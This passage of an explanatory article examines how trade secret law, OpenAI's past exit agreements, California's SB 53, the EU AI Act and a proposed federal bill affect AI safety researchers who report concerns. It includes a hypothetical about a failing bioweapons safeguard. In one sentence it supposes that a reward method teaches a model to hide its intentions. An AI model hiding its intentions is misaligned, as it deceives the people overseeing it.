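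Apple has got further than xAI did in obtaining evidence. In October Davila ordered OpenAI to answer some of Apple's requests for records on a faster schedule and allowed Apple to question three individuals, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports. The next day OpenAI made a similar accusation, that a former worker had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Davila has not decided whether either accusation is true.

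### What a safety researcher can take to a new job

California refuses to enforce nearly all non-compete agreements, so a safety researcher can leave OpenAI and immediately start work at Anthropic. Some other states let a company block the move by arguing that the employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar job. California's courts reject that argument because, as Tishler explains, accepting it would turn every confidentiality agreement into a non-compete.

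The researcher can take her skills, her judgement and anything her old employer has published, but not documents or specific confidential findings. Suppose she discovered that a certain way of rewarding a model teaches it to hide its intentions. Telling her new colleagues could help them avoid the same mistake, but knowledge of what doesn't work can be a trade secret. Lin's ruling helps the new employer, which may ask what she worked on, but it doesn't protect the researcher if she answers in too much detail.

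Employees who change companies therefore take their general skills with them easily, but they are less likely to pass on specific warnings. It is hard to know how often warnings go unshared. xAI and Apple sued over alleged copying of code, documents and designs. A conversation about a failed safeguard would be much harder to detect, and the damage from it would be hard to value. But Li lost a job because of the order against him, before any trial, and a cautious researcher might decide that a helpful remark isn't worth the risk. Developers could reduce that risk with little effort by telling departing staff which safety findings they may share.

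### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 OpenAI was using contracts that restricted much more than the disclosure of trade secrets. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported in May that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, even using public facts, and could not reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity (shares in the company's profits they had already earned), which for many was worth millions of dollars.

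Part of the story came out because Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned that spring and refused to sign. He said publicly that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth because of his refusal. Other former employees showed Piper their documents.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Days later Vox published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. He may still not have known about the provision, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. But the threat could work without being carried out, because an employee with a few weeks or less to decide had no way of knowing that OpenAI would never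 use it.

Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them, and removed the terms from its exit documents. Those it released could now say that they thought OpenAI was careless, but they still had a duty to protect confidential information, which might bar them from revealing the test results behind that view.

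That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from talking to regulators. They alleged that employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make these disclosures.

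### The federal immunity, element by element

Congress added an immunity for whistleblowers to trade secret law in 2016, as part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act. It is section 1833(b) of the US Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, and each part of it matters:

- **Who.** The immunity covers "an individual". Contractors and consultants can use it as well as employees. An evaluation organisation such as METR is not an individual, so the wording seems to protect its staff but not METR itself.
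- **From what.** The individual has no criminal or civil liability under federal or state trade secret law. The section doesn't mention claims for breach of contract, and it doesn't stop an employer from firing anyone.
- **To whom.** The individual must disclose the secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly. Officials of the EU's AI Office are not on the list.
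- **Why.** The sole purpose must be to report or investigate a "suspected violation of law". The suspicion can turn out to be wrong.
- **In court.** The immunity also covers a document filed under seal in a lawsuit. Someone who sues over retaliation may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, on similar conditions.
- **Notice.** Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that explains how to report violations. One that doesn't can still sue the employee, but can't recover extra damages or legal fees from her.
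- **Limits.** The immunity doesn't excuse other illegal acts, such as breaking into a system to get the information.

In a hypothetical case, three employees of a large frontier developer in California each have an internal report showing that a safeguard meant to stop AI models from helping with biological weapons often fails.

Maya finds that the company has publicly claimed the opposite. California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so she sends the report in confidence to the state's attorney general. She meets every condition, so the company can't successfully sue her under trade secret law.

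Tom's company has described the failure accurately and followed its own published safety framework, but he thinks it should not release the model. He sends the same report to the same official. The immunity doesn't cover him because he doesn't suspect that the company broke any law. He would be safer if he could find a law it might have broken, so people in his position have a reason to present a safety problem as a legal one.

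Priya gives the report to a journalist because she thinks customers should know. The immunity doesn't apply, whether or not the company has broken the law. She probably hasn't committed the federal crime of trade secret theft, which requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the secret's owner. But the company could sue her for damages and for breach of her confidentiality agreement.

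### California's protection from retaliation

Maya also needs to keep her job. California's general whistleblower law already protected employees who report a suspected violation of the law to the government or to a manager. SB 53 has made that protection more useful by giving developers new duties, so employees have more kinds of violations they can report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives several examples of these violations, including failing to report a safety incident or to follow a published framework.

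SB 53 also offers Tom some protection. It covers employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These "covered employees" are protected when they report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and developers are barred from using contracts to stop them.

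Tom must still have reasonable cause to believe that the danger reaches SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the harm from a new technology is very hard to estimate. If he works on the company's billing software, he probably isn't a covered employee. SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators or contractors, although developers often hire contractors to test their models. The company might also threaten to sue him under federal trade secret law, which a state can't rewrite, though he would have a good argument that the company can't enforce a duty of secrecy that California forbids.

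If the company fires him anyway, he can sue, and the company must then show it had a legitimate reason. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the main deterrent is damages in a lawsuit. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees and give their boards a summary of the reports every quarter. That could help if managers have been hiding a problem from directors.

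Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI shows how hard Tom's position was before SB 53. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that Kim, an engineer who left in September 2025, says xAI fired him for repeatedly warning about Grok's safety and bias. SB 53 did not take effect until the following January. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) reports that his complaint therefore ties his concerns to possible violations of existing laws on consumer protection, unfair business practices, internet regulation, and weapons and explosives. Some of those concerns, such as Grok spreading information about weapons of mass destruction, would fit SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk much more naturally.

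### The EU's reporting tool and a federal bill

The AI Office has an encrypted online tool through which people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously. The Office must tell them within three months what it has done, or within six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report such breaches from retaliation. The directive also shields them from trade secret claims if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

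AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says contractors and suppliers can also use the tool, but the legal protection covers only people whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report, but she would have to rely on staying anonymous. The federal trade secret immunity would not cover her either.

If Tom worked in Dublin, he would be better protected than in California. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an inadequate safeguard against biological weapons could be a breach. Priya could also be protected there, because the directive covers public disclosures if the authorities have failed to act in time or if the person making the disclosure reasonably believes that the danger is imminent.

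US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who tell federal officials, members of Congress or their own managers about a violation of federal law involving AI, or about a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

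| | Maya: tells a regulator about a broken law | Tom: tells a regulator about a lawful danger | Priya: tells a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal trade secret immunity | Protected from trade secret claims, but not from dismissal | No | No |
| California law, including SB 53 | Yes | Only if he is a covered employee and the risk is catastrophic | No |
| EU rules, with a contract under EU law | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act | Probably, if the danger amounts to a breach | Sometimes, usually after she has told the authorities |
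| Federal bill, if passed | Yes, if it is a federal law | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | No |

The federal bill would help Tom more than any other employee. Many of the dangers that worry safety researchers are too new for any specific law to forbid, and he may know about one months before an outside evaluator could find it. The simplest way to fix the trade secret immunity would be to let him report a serious danger to an official in confidence. The company would lose little, since the official would not be a competitor and the information would stay secret.

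Priya's case is harder, because a journalist can't be made to keep a company's training methods from its rivals. But OpenAI changed its exit terms within a week because former employees took them to a reporter. Under the EU's approach, an employee normally goes to the authorities first, and to the public if the authorities fail to act. That would protect at least some disclosures to journalists.
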